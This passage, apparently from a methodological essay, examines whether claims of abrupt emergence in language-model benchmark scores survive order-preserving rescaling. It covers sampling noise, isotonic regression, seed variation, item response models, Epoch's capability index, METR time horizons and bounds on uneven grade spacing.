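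*Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (2026) combines four safety measures for twelve models. It rescales each measure so that the worst of the twelve gets 0 and the best gets 100, then takes the geometric mean (the fourth root of the product of the four scores). The zero on each measure therefore depends on which model did worst. Marichal and Mesiar's paper includes a result that would support a geometric mean if each measure had a true zero, because changing the units would then multiply every model's result by the same factor. Suppose model A scores 20 and 80 on two measures rescaled this way and model B scores 45 and 45, so that B leads by 45 to 40. If a far worse model joins the comparison and doubles the range of only the first measure, A's 20 becomes 60 and B's first 45 becomes 72.5. A now leads by about 69 to 57, although neither model has changed.

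*Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* offers its composite only as a description, and warns that the composite counts attack success rate twice, because two of its four measures are closely correlated. One result is still invariant. Gemini 2.5 Pro has a composite of 100, so it must have been the best of the twelve models on all four measures, unless the score was rounded up. If one model is at least as good as another on every benchmark and better on one, that remains true under any strictly increasing relabelling of the separate scales. This is the counterpart of first-order dominance, with benchmarks in place of thresholds. The paper also remarks that the small model Phi-3.5-mini, at about 78, is closer to the large models than to its peers. That remark compares distances, so it doesn't survive relabelling.

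In most pairs of models, each model wins on some benchmarks. We can then count how many benchmarks each one wins, and this count also stays the same when each benchmark's scores are relabelled separately. Marichal and Mesiar's theorem doesn't rule this out, because the count compares two models directly instead of giving each a score. But the counts may not produce a consistent ranking. Suppose one benchmark ranks three models X, Y, Z, a second ranks them Y, Z, X, and a third ranks them Z, X, Y. Then X beats Y on two of the three benchmarks, Y beats Z on two, and Z beats X on two.

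Averaging each model's rank across benchmarks always gives a ranking, but the order of two models can depend on which others are in the comparison. Suppose A beats B on two benchmarks out of three. With only these two models, A's average rank is 1.33 and B's is 1.67, so A is ahead. Now add two models that come below both on the first two benchmarks and between B and A on the third. A's ranks become 1, 1 and 4, which average 2. B's are still 2, 2 and 1, which average 1.67, so B moves ahead.

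## Separating real order from sampling noise

The test of invariance applies to a model's true score, such as the share it would get right of an unlimited number of questions of the same kind. Researchers can only estimate this score from a limited set of questions, usually with one trained model per size. Chance can therefore create a tie, a trough or a crossing in the estimated scores, which rescaling can't do.

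### Ties at zero

Suppose a small model has a true accuracy of 0.1% and a larger one has 0.8%. On a test of 100 questions, the small model gets everything wrong with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%, and the larger one with probability 0.992¹⁰⁰, or about 45%. Both therefore score zero about 40% of the time, and the plot shows a plateau even though the larger model is eight times as accurate. The larger model scores higher only about 52% of the time.

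A model can score zero on 100 questions even if its true accuracy is above zero. A model with a true accuracy of 3% would score zero about 5% of the time, so "0%" on the plot means the true accuracy is probably below 3%.

With about 330 questions, the chance that both models score zero falls below 5%, but this isn't enough to rank them reliably. For that we need the standard formula for comparing two frequencies p and q:

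questions per model ≈ 7.85 × (p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)) / (q − p)²

The constant 7.85 gives an 80% chance of finding a significant difference at the usual 5% level. For accuracies of 0.1% and 0.8%, the formula gives about 1,430 questions. This approximation is rough because the models would get only about 1 and 11 questions right, but an exact test has nearly the same chance of finding the difference (78%). About 1,100 questions are enough if both models answer the same ones and the larger model gets right every question that the smaller one does.

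Ties at the level of random guessing are harder to break than ties at zero, because guessing adds noise. By the same formula, separating 25% from 27% on a four-option multiple-choice test takes about 7,500 questions. MMLU has enough questions for this, but many smaller benchmarks don't.

Testing on more questions can reveal a difference between models that seemed tied, as it did for the small GPT-3 models in Schaeffer and colleagues' experiment, but it can't prove that two models are exactly equal. If two models each get 25% of 10,000 questions right, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between them extends about 1.2 percentage points on either side of zero. That margin is a distance, so it doesn't survive monotone rescaling. On an ordinal score, a plateau therefore means only that no difference has been detected yet, and it should be reported with the number of questions used.

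### Dips and troughs

Chance can also make a measured curve fall where the true curve rises. Suppose five models have true accuracies of 60%, 61%, 62%, 63% and 64%, and each answers 400 questions. Each score has a standard error of about 2.4 points, so any two neighbouring models have a 39% chance of scoring in the wrong order. On average, about 1.5 of the four steps in the measured curve will go down.

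Isotonic regression helps to tell such accidents from real reversals. It finds the curve closest to the observed scores, by squared distance, that never falls. The usual method is the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm, which Busing and Claramunt Gonzalez (2022) provide as free software in *monotone*. Whenever a score is lower than the one before it, the algorithm replaces both with their average, and it keeps merging neighbours until the curve never falls.

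In the earlier example, five models score 40, 30, 20, 35 and 60. The first two scores merge into 35, which is still above 20, so the first three merge into 30. The fitted curve is 30, 30, 30, 35, 60. Only the first and third scores move, by 10 points each, so the misfit is 10² + 10² = 200.

To judge whether a misfit of 200 is large, we assume the fitted curve is correct and simulate the test many times with the same number of questions. We refit the isotonic regression to each set of simulated scores and record its misfit. With 100 questions per model, fewer than 1% of the simulations have a misfit of 200 or more, so the real curve almost certainly falls somewhere. With 25 questions per model, well over 10% do, so the fall could easily be sampling noise.

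The misfit is a sum of squared distances, so squaring the scores first would change it. This is acceptable because we use the distances only to measure noise, and we know how noisy a count of right answers is. The conclusion, that some larger model is worse than a smaller one, is only about order.

A trough requires a reliable fall followed by a reliable rise. In the example, with 100 questions per model, the score drops by 20 points from the first model to the third (3.2 standard errors), then climbs by 40 points (6.3 standard errors). The trough is real, but its location is less certain. The third model scores only 10 points below the second (1.6 standard errors), so the second could be the true low point.

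For longer curves, such as one with a point for every checkpoint saved during training, *MonotonicityTest* (Huynh, 2025) implements a related test by Hall and Heckman. The user sets the minimum length of the stretches of curve that the test examines. According to the manual on R-universe, a shorter minimum makes the test more sensitive to local dips.

The null hypothesis in all these tests is that the curve never falls. A small study will rarely provide enough evidence to reject it, so finding no significant fall is weak support for the claim that every larger model is better. That claim requires a reliable rise at every step.

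### Crossings need evidence on both sides

Suppose family A leads family B by 50% to 45% at a small size and trails by 60% to 66% at a large one, with 400 questions per model. The gap has changed by 11 points, with a standard error of about 4.9 points, so the interaction is significant on a standard test (p = 0.025). But A's lead at the small size is only 1.4 standard errors, and B's lead at the large size is 1.8. These results are fairly good evidence that the gap in accuracy changed, but not that B overtook A.

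The change of lead is the only feature that rescaling cannot remove, so it needs its own test. If the lead never changes, one family is at least as good as the other at every size. To reject this, we need A to lead reliably at one size and B at another. With 1,600 questions per model, the same scores would give leads of 2.8 and 3.5 standard errors, enough to reject it.

The more comparisons researchers make, the stronger the evidence each one needs. Tay and colleagues compared ten designs, which form 45 pairs, and testing each pair at four sizes would take 180 comparisons. If all ten designs were equally good, about nine of those comparisons would still look significant at the 5% level. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. Each lead then has to exceed about 3.5 standard errors, compared with only 1.96 for two families and two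 sizes.

The same correction works for a single curve. Five models form ten pairs, so to count as real, a drop between any two should exceed about 2.6 standard errors. The 20-point drop in the earlier example meets this threshold. The *monotonicity* package on R-universe, built for asset-return data, includes a test of this type. The Bonferroni correction is conservative, especially when the comparisons overlap, so it will miss some real reversals.

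### Testing whether any rescaling would do

Curves that don't cross can still rule out a parallel pattern on every scale, as Loftus's table of three families and three sizes showed. That argument took the scores as exact. Dunn and Anderson's *The monotonic linear model* (2024) supplies the missing statistical test. It assumes that

score = F(family effect + size effect)

where F can be any increasing function. If this fits, the interaction is removable, because undoing F makes the curves parallel.

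We fit the model by searching over rankings. Each choice of family and size effects puts the models in some order. We run an isotonic regression along each order that such effects can produce and keep the order with the smallest misfit. To find out how much misfit noise alone would cause, we simulate data from the best fit and repeat the whole search on each simulated dataset. *continuous_cmr*, software for a closely related method, draws 1,000 samples by default.

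In Loftus's table, the violation disappears if we replace the 50 for R's small model and the 55 for P's large one with their average, 52.5. The misfit is only 2.5² + 2.5² = 12.5. If the scores were accuracies on 100 questions, the standard error of the difference would be about 7 points, so a 5-point difference in the wrong direction would not be surprising. With 10,000 questions, the standard error would be 0.7 points, and noise would no longer be a plausible explanation.

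Dunn and Anderson (2023), in *Measurement of memory*, apply the method to three experiments on recognition memory. People studied items once, twice or four times and later had to tell them from new ones. Each experiment also varied a second factor:

- whether people saw or heard the items
- whether they read each item or generated it from a cue
- whether they gave the task their full attention

In the theory under test, every item feels familiar to some degree, and people call an item old if it feels familiar enough. Studying an item shifts the whole distribution of familiarity upwards without changing its shape. F has to be free because nobody knows that shape.

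The data fitted this theory in all three experiments. *A shift representable signal detection model of recognition memory* describes the recovered shape as skewed towards low values, whereas researchers usually assume a bell curve. Dunn and Anderson also report that the method fails to recover a shape when a rival theory is true, so the fit wasn't guaranteed.

Pharmacologists use a similar comparison to test whether two drugs strengthen each other. *A shape-constrained regression and wild bootstrap framework for reproducible drug synergy testing* fits two surfaces to cell survival at different doses. Both surfaces can only fall as the doses rise, but in one of them the two drugs' effects must also be additive. The method converts survival to log-odds and keeps that scale fixed, so it tests for interaction only on that scale. Another increasing transformation might remove an interaction that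 it finds.

### Birnbaum's warning

Any test with a flexible F fits the scale to the data. Birnbaum (1982), in *On rescaling data to fit the model*, criticised a procedure by Carterette and Anderson for ignoring this. They transformed each repetition of an experiment separately to make its interaction as small as possible, then ran an ordinary significance test on the transformed scores as though they had fixed the transformations in advance. Birnbaum objected that nobody had shown that the test statistic still followed its textbook distribution.

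His counterexample shows how badly this can go wrong. Read as four model families at two sizes, it looks like this:

| Family | Small | Large | Small, transformed | Large, transformed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 5 | 8 | 6 | 8 |
| 3 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 8 |
| 4 | 9 | 10 | 10 | 12 |

Families 2 and 3 cross in the original scores. After the transformation, every family gains exactly 2 points, and the crossing is gone. No strictly increasing function can remove a crossing, but Carterette and Anderson allowed *weakly* increasing functions, which can tie scores that were different, as this one ties 5 with 6 and 7 with 8. Repeating the experiment doesn't help if each repetition gets its own transformation, because the same crossing can vanish every time.

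The significance test is still a problem in modern software. An example in SAS's *The TRANSREG Procedure* fits flexible increasing functions to three predictors. The exact number of degrees of freedom used by the fit is unknown, so the program prints a liberal and a conservative version of the test. Together they show only that the true p-value lies between 0.8462 and 0.9997. Both bounds lead to the same conclusion here, but SAS cautions that results aren't always so clear.

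Using noise to choose a scale, for instance the one on which all scores are equally noisy, requires an assumption about how noise varies along the hidden scale. Birnbaum constructed data in which the typical scores were 25, 50 and 100 in the first row and doubled from each row to the next. If the noise is equal everywhere on the hidden scale, the two factors add and there is no interaction. If the noise grows in proportion to the hidden value, the same data fit a theory in which the factors multiply. Birnbaum noted that few theories predict how noise behaves.

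He preferred what he called scale-free tests, whose conclusions are the same under every monotone transformation. A researcher who wants to fit a scale can choose it on half of the questions and test the claim on the other half, or refit it in every simulated dataset.

### One size, many outcomes

A larger test set measures a trained model more precisely, but it can't show how another model of the same size would have turned out. Zhao and colleagues, whose sharp and smooth curves came from different random seeds, trained 250 models at each size on counting and 200 at each size on addition. The addition models were trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the runs split into a group that mostly succeeded and a group that mostly failed. The most common result jumped at a certain size, but the share of runs with more than 20% accuracy rose gradually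 around that size.

Suppose the chance that a training run learns a task is 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% at four increasing model sizes, and one model is trained at each size, as in an ordinary scaling curve. The curve will show a single clean jump 54% of the time, fall at some point 39% of the time, and stay flat 8% of the time because all four models succeed or all four fail. None of these curves shows the steady rise in the chance of success.

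Zhao and colleagues found the same split in real language models. Retraining these from scratch takes a lot of compute, so they instead took Qwen2.5 models, randomly reinitialized the last attention layer and the output layer, and continued training on news text mixed with MMLU questions, repeating this 80 times for each mixture. When MMLU made up 10% of the data, the runs with 0.5 billion parameters split into a group that scored near 0%, because it never learned to answer in the right format, and a group that scored 25% or above. All the runs with 1.5 billion parameters scored around chance or better. These runs may differ from each other more or less than models trained independently from scratch would.

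A mean can hide the split between runs that succeed and runs that fail. In a third experiment, small models learned to turn English statements into questions, with 80 runs per setting. Runs with three layers scored around 70%. With six layers, most runs scored 100% and some scored 0%. If 70% of the six-layer runs had succeeded, the two means would have been about the same, although hardly any six-layer run would have scored near 70%.

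The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy with the loss on the correct answers. For the 10% mixture, a statistical test rejected a single cluster (p < 0.001). This is good evidence that a pass mark didn't cause the split, but a monotone rescaling can still remove the clusters, because the theorem about rising lists lets us relabel 80 different scores so that they are evenly spaced. Rescaling doesn't change the share of runs that beat a fixed reference, such as random guessing.

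A mean over seeds is also an average of ordinal scores, so a monotone rescaling can reverse which of two sizes has the higher mean, unless one size's score distribution first-order stochastically dominates the other's. The dip in the counting models' mean accuracy may therefore depend on the labels. Suppose 80% of runs at one size score 90 and the rest score 5, while at the next size 60% score 98 and the rest score 5. The mean falls from 73 to about 61. If we relabel 90 as 50, which preserves the order of the scores, the mean instead rises from 41 to about 61.

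Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, avoid both problems by counting successful runs. They used Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds per size. One task was to continue a repeated string of numbers, and a run succeeded if the model's most probable next token was correct at the end of training. Some seeds of the smaller models never learned the task, while all ten did at 160 million and 410 million parameters. The successful runs learned it at very different times, though larger models learned it earlier on average.

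Ten runs at each size also give only a coarse estimate of the success rate. If the true rate is 74%, all ten runs will succeed about 5% of the time. Ten successes out of ten is significantly better than five out of ten, but not significantly better than six. Separating success rates of 40% and 60% would take about 94 runs at each size, according to the formula for test questions, which is impractical for large models.

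### An order of work

These checks are cheapest in the following order, because each can make the later ones unnecessary:

1. Decide on the smallest difference in accuracy that would matter, and calculate how many questions it takes to detect it.
2. Where models tie, add questions. If the tie remains, report the highest accuracy that the data allow.
3. Run an isotonic regression and compare its misfit with simulations. Before calling a fall a trough, check for a reliable rise after it.
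4. Accept a crossing only if each family has a reliable lead somewhere, after correcting for every pair and size examined.
5. Train more seeds at the sizes on either side of the tie, trough or crossing, since those runs decide whether it is real. Report the number of successful runs as well as the mean.

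## What can still be said about abruptness

More test questions and training runs make the curve more accurate, but its sharpness still depends on the numbers chosen as labels. We therefore need to restate a claim of abruptness about an ordinal score using only order, or support it with evidence that the score is more than ordinal or with a limit on how uneven a relabelling may be.

In an invented example, a judge grades responses from a family of models on a scale of 1 to 5, and each model has ten times the training compute of the one before.

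| Model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 50% | 20% | 20% | 10% | 0% | 1.9 |
| Medium | 20% | 30% | 30% | 20% | 0% | 2.5 |
| Large | 10% | 20% | 20% | 10% | 40% | 3.5 |

The mean rises by 0.6 in the first step and by 1.0 in the second, so 62.5% of the total rise occurs in the second step. Each model's score distribution first-order stochastically dominates the previous model's, so the mean rises at both steps under every order-preserving relabelling, but the second step's share of the rise can change.

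### Claims that use only order

When one response is drawn at random from the large model and one from the medium model, the large model's response gets the higher grade 62% of the time, and the two tie 16% of the time. If a tie counts as half a win, the large model wins 70% of the comparisons. The medium model wins 66% of its comparisons with the small one. By this measure the two steps are nearly equal, although the mean rises by two thirds more from medium to large than from small to medium. Relabelling can't change either percentage, because each comparison depends only on which of two grades is higher.

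The win rate has a ceiling, though. Once every response from the larger model beats every response from the smaller one, it stays at 100% however much further the larger model improves. It also tells us little about accuracy. If the only grades are right and wrong, a model with accuracy p beats one with accuracy q at a rate of

1/2 + (p − q)/2

which is just the vertical gap in another form.

The win rate also depends on the choice of prompts. Suppose the smaller model gets a 4 on an easy prompt and a 1 on a hard one, while the larger model gets a 5 and a 2. The larger model wins every comparison on the same prompt. If we draw the two prompts separately, it wins only 75% of the time, because its answer to the hard prompt is sometimes compared with the smaller model's answer to the easy one. Comparing answers to the same prompt is usually better, since it doesn't require a 4 on one prompt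 to mean the same as a 4 on another. Even then, adding prompts on which both models get full marks pulls the win rate towards 50%.

When a benchmark gives each model only a single score, we can count how many other models score between two neighbouring sizes in a family. Suppose a family's four sizes score 12, 15, 19 and 71, and ten reference models score 5, 13, 14, 16, 17, 18, 30, 74, 80 and 90. The last step makes up 88% of the family's rise but passes only one reference model, while the first step passes two and the second passes three. A monotone rescaling keeps all the scores in the same order, so these counts stay the same.

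These counts depend on which reference models are on the list. Adding eight slightly different versions of one model, all scoring about 50, would raise the last count from one to nine. Researchers should therefore choose the reference models before they see the curve, and perhaps allow only one per developer. Different test questions could also rank the same reference models differently.

The closest measure to sharpness is the increase in training scale, along the horizontal axis, that takes a family from one score level to another, whereas a horizontal gap compares two families at one level. Suppose a family's scores rise with size, and it has models with 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100 billion parameters. It overtakes reference model P between 3 and 10 billion parameters, and reference model Q between 10 and 30 billion. Getting from P's level to Q's therefore takes at most a tenfold increase, from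 3 to 30 billion. If another family needs at least a hundredfold increase, the first family covers that range more abruptly under every monotone rescaling.

But the result holds only between P and Q, and another pair of reference models could reverse it. If P and Q are nearly equal, any model family will pass from one to the other quickly. A sensible choice would be random guessing as the lower level and a model that people already find good enough for the task as the upper level. This would replace Wei and colleagues' "near chance" and "well above" with two levels that anyone can check.

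### Item response models

Item response models, which come from educational testing, use more information than a ranking. They take the record of which questions each model answered correctly and place models and questions on one scale. In a common version, a model of ability θ answers a question of difficulty b correctly with probability

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

where a measures how steeply success rises with ability. (This is the same logistic curve that Choi and colleagues use for judges' grades.) With a = 1, a model whose ability equals the question's difficulty succeeds half the time. A model one unit higher succeeds 73% of the time, and a model two units higher succeeds 88% of the time. The fitting procedure looks for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce the record.

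Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the probabilities unchanged. So does doubling them all and halving every a. Most other changes to the ability scale would spoil the fit if we kept the same formula. Given the logistic curve, ability is therefore on an interval scale, and the claim that most of the rise in ability falls within one tenfold increase in compute holds under every rescaling that the model allows.

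The weak point is the curve. Take a = 1 and write φ for exp(θ) and δ for exp(b). The formula becomes

P = φ / (φ + δ)

which is the Bradley–Terry formula with a question as the opponent. It gives exactly the same probabilities, so no record of answers can favour one version over the other. But four models with abilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3 on the first scale have abilities of 1, 2.7, 7.4 and 20.1 on the second. Steady progress has become a curve with 67% of its rise in the last step. We could use any other strictly increasing function of θ in the same way, as long as we changed the curve to match.

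People who work on educational tests have long disagreed about what follows from this. Those who accept the interval scale can point to a special property of the first version. When a is the same for every question, all the curves have the same shape, and difficulty only shifts them sideways. With a = 1, a gain of one unit multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7 on every question, easy or hard. Real data could easily have broken this pattern. For example, if larger models tripled their odds on easy questions and barely improved them on hard ones, no choice of abilities and difficulties would fit.

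Sceptics can reply that this is a regularity in the odds, and they seem to be right that nothing in the data establishes that multiplying the odds by the same factor always represents the same gain in ability. The regularity is still useful. "Between these two sizes, the odds of success rose tenfold on every question" is a claim about frequencies, so it needs no scale for ability. It also depends less on the mix of easy and hard questions than a jump in accuracy does. But if questions differ in a, the same gain in ability multiplies the odds by different amounts on different questions, so we can no longer make this simple statement.

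### Epoch's capability scale

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, fits the same curve to whole benchmarks, using a model's average score on a benchmark in place of its chance of answering one question correctly. The paper uses 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. It fixes the scale's zero and unit by giving WinoGrande, a test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, the original GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

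This makes it possible to compare models that never took the same test, but averages carry less information than answers to individual questions. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves roughly doubles its weight in the fit, even though no model's answers have changed. The single scale also hides specialization. Anthropic's Claude models do better than predicted on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and several do worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images.

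The researchers also tried a curve that is flat at 0%, rises in a straight line and is flat again at 100%. It explained 86.8% of the variation in scores, about the same as the logistic curve's 86.4%, so a good fit isn't enough to establish the shape. Yet the two curves can space models differently. On a single benchmark, scores of 50%, 73%, 88% and 95% represent equal steps in capability on the logistic curve. On the straight line, those steps shrink from 23 points to 15 and then 7. Combining many benchmarks should reduce the disagreement, because most models then fall in the middle of some benchmark's range, where the two curves are similar.

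One use of the scale is to look for accelerations. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* plots the best models' capabilities against release date and fits two straight lines. The slope rises from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year in April 2024. This is a factor of 1.95, just below the researchers' threshold of two. In simulated data without any acceleration, the method wrongly reported one 38% of the time on average.

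A sudden change of slope is slightly more robust than a sharp rise. A smooth rescaling multiplies the slopes just before and just after the break by the same number, so their ratio stays at 1.95. Only a rescaling that itself bends at exactly that capability can change the ratio. But nobody can observe the slopes at the break itself. The estimate comes from straight lines fitted to long stretches on either side, and fitting two lines this way will produce a break in any curve that steepens gradually. Replacing each capability C by exp(C) would turn steady progress into such a curve.

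Epoch AI now publishes an index built in this way from 41 benchmarks. It calls an index value on its own "an abstract number", so it also publishes curves that convert the value into expected scores on each benchmark. Readers can use these curves to restate a jump in the index as changes in accuracy, which can at least be interpreted as frequencies.

In November 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published an assessment of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. According to a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic's scores on its own version of Epoch's index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR also described this as about two years of historical progress in one year.

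The second wording still needs an interval scale, even though it sounds like a horizontal gap, because it compares the past year's progress, which covers levels that Anthropic's models hadn't reached before, with progress between lower levels. An ordinal version would need another developer that took two years to cover the same range. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't easily look for other support.

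### Task length in human time

METR is better known for a measure with an external unit, human working time. It gives people and models the same tasks and records how long the people take. Witkin explains in *Against the METR graph* that METR then fits a logistic curve to a model's success rate and finds the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. This length is the model's time horizon. It resembles the horizon length of Sinha and colleagues, but is measured in human working time instead of steps.

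Time has a true zero and a unit, so "the horizon doubled" means the same in minutes and hours. An acceleration can also be stated without an arbitrary scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* cites an earlier analysis of METR's data in which the doubling time may have fallen from seven months to four in 2024, an acceleration by a factor of 1.75. The factor would be the same if a task's true difficulty were the square or the square root of its length, because both doubling times would change in the same proportion.

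The same paper links its capability scale to METR's unit. A formula fitted to the models that appear in both datasets is

time horizon = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

so each additional unit of capability multiplies the horizon by about 40. The fit is fairly close, with an R² of 0.85. This gives equal differences in capability a meaning outside the statistical model, as equal multiplications of task length. It doesn't show that a doubling of task length always takes the same improvement in ability.

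The measured trend then depends on the human times. Witkin objects that METR's tasks are unrealistic and that the people who provided the times were a small, biased sample. If these people took twice as long as a typical professional on every task, every horizon would double and the doubling time would stay the same. But if they took twice as long on short tasks and five times as long on long ones, the horizon would seem to grow faster than it does.

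Horizon estimates also depend on the set of tasks. When METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models with a new task suite in January, the estimates changed somewhat, though most stayed within the earlier confidence intervals. Estimates become much less reliable once a model can do some of the hardest tasks. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) notes that METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The previous leader, GPT-5.2, had an estimate of about 6 hours. Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration could be a statistical artefact.

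The full title of METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (20 November 2026), adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarizing a report in MIT Technology Review, describes continued exponential growth in some capabilities. The update adds much longer tasks, but the times humans need for them are estimates, so any claim about the growth of the horizon on these tasks depends on how accurate those estimates are. If people underestimate long projects more than short ones, as they well might, growth will look slower than it is.

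The update also includes tasks that call for judgement, and models did worse on these. When METR's staff scored evaluations designed by models, they found none useful. A count of useful designs can stay at zero and then appear to jump, just as an exact-match score can.

### Limiting how uneven the grades can be

Averages of graded responses have no such outside unit, but few people would claim that the step from 4 to 5 is a thousand times larger than the step from 3 to 4. In *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026) therefore measure how far a relabelling departs from even spacing, and look for the one closest to even spacing that overturns a result. Their data come from wellbeing surveys in which people rate their satisfaction with life.

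Take the gaps between neighbouring labels and scale them so that they add up to 1. The cost of a relabelling is

cost = standard deviation of the gaps / largest possible standard deviation

The standard deviation of the gaps between adjacent grades, divided by its largest possible value, measures how uneven the gaps are. This ratio is 0 if the gaps are all equal and 1 if a single gap takes up the whole range. With K grades and a range of 1, the largest possible standard deviation is √(K − 2)/(K − 1), or about 0.433 for five grades.

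In the earlier example of a reversal, half of model A's responses got a 1 and half got a 4, while all of model B's got a 3. Suppose the scale had run from 1 to 5, with no response getting a 5. B still has the higher mean, 3 against 2.5. For the means to tie, the step from 3 to 4 must equal the distance from 1 to 3. The least uneven gaps that do this are 2/11, 2/11, 4/11 and 3/11, which give labels of 1, 1.73, 2.45, 3.91 and 5. Both means are then 2.45. The gaps have a standard deviation of 0.075, so the cost is 0.075/0.433, or about 0.17. A slightly larger step from 3 to 4 puts A ahead.

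Kaiser and Lepinteur also give a formula that finds the least cost directly. For two models, let D be the difference in means with labels 1 to K, and let V be the variance of the differences in threshold shares. If the resulting gaps are all positive, the least cost is

|D| / ((K − 1) × √((K − 2) × V))

Here the differences in threshold shares are −0.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 0, so D is −0.5 and V is about 0.172. The formula again gives 0.17.

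To find out how uneven a scale can plausibly be, they asked 1,127 people in the United States and Britain to rate their life satisfaction from 0 to 10, then move sliders along a line to show how far apart they had taken the grades to be. The sliders started in random positions, so that an even layout wouldn't be the default. The average unevenness was between 0.15 and 0.20, depending on whom the researchers excluded and how they corrected for lack of effort, and they treat this range as plausible. Other methods mostly gave 0.12 to 0.17. The reversal in the example therefore requires a scale about as uneven as the average respondent's.

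Next, they re-ran the regressions in 73 economics papers on wellbeing. A plausible relabelling could reverse the sign of about 25% of the 28,522 estimated effects. When any relabelling was allowed, the share was about 60%. But 81% of these effects belonged to control variables, such as age or marital status, that the papers hadn't printed. A plausible relabelling could reverse hardly any of the effects that the papers discussed and found significant at the 5% level.

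The relative sizes of effects were much less robust. In the studies that included both unemployment and income, the average ratio of the two effects could range from −2 to −5 under plausible relabellings. Claims of abruptness are open to the same problem, because sharpness is also a ratio, of the rise in one stretch to the total rise.

We can apply the same limit to the family at the start of this section. The share of responses at or above each grade rises by 40 percentage points, whichever grade above 1 we choose. The second step provides 25% of this rise for grade 2, 50% for grade 3, 75% for grade 4 and all of it for grade 5. With even labels, the mean gives these thresholds equal weight, so the second step provides 62.5% of the rise in the mean. Unlimited relabelling can move this share anywhere between 25% and 100%. If the cost can't exceed 0.20, the share stays between about 53% and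 72%, so the claim that more than half of the rise came in the second step holds for every plausible relabelling. The claim fails at a cost of about 0.26, when the gaps between labels are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1.

However, a single limit on average unevenness can mislead. On the original scale from 1 to 4, the most even spacing that ties models A and B has an average unevenness of 0.25, compared with 0.17 when the scale includes an extra grade that no response received. Adding that grade moves the reversal into the plausible range, although the condition for a tie hasn't changed. It may be more useful to ask directly whether the step from 3 to 4 could be as large as the distance from 1 to 3. Average unevenness also doesn't depend on where a wide gap occurs, so a limit on it would rule out a very large gap even where we already expect one, as between the rude reply and the recipe for a poison.

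Another problem with using the range of 0.15 to 0.20 for language models that act as judges is that all the evidence for it comes from people. Nearly a third of the respondents had a cost of 0.2 or more, but their departures from even spacing were largely idiosyncratic, so they should partly cancel out in a large survey. A single judge's departures would not cancel out if it graded every response. Choi and colleagues also note that judges use the same scale differently; for example, one may give all five grades and another effectively only three.

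One of Kaiser and Lepinteur's other methods could be adapted to judges. They asked people to rate their height from 0 to 10 and then report it in ordinary units, and used the average height at each grade to work out the gaps between grades. Researchers could similarly have a judge grade answers containing known numbers of factual errors. Suppose the answers graded 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 contained 0, 1, 2, 5 and 9 errors on average. The gaps would be 1, 1, 3 and 4 errors, which gives a cost of 0.33, well above the human average. Applying that figure to grades for harmfulness would assume that the judge spaces them as it does grades for errors, just as the height method assumes that people rate their height and their happiness in the same way.
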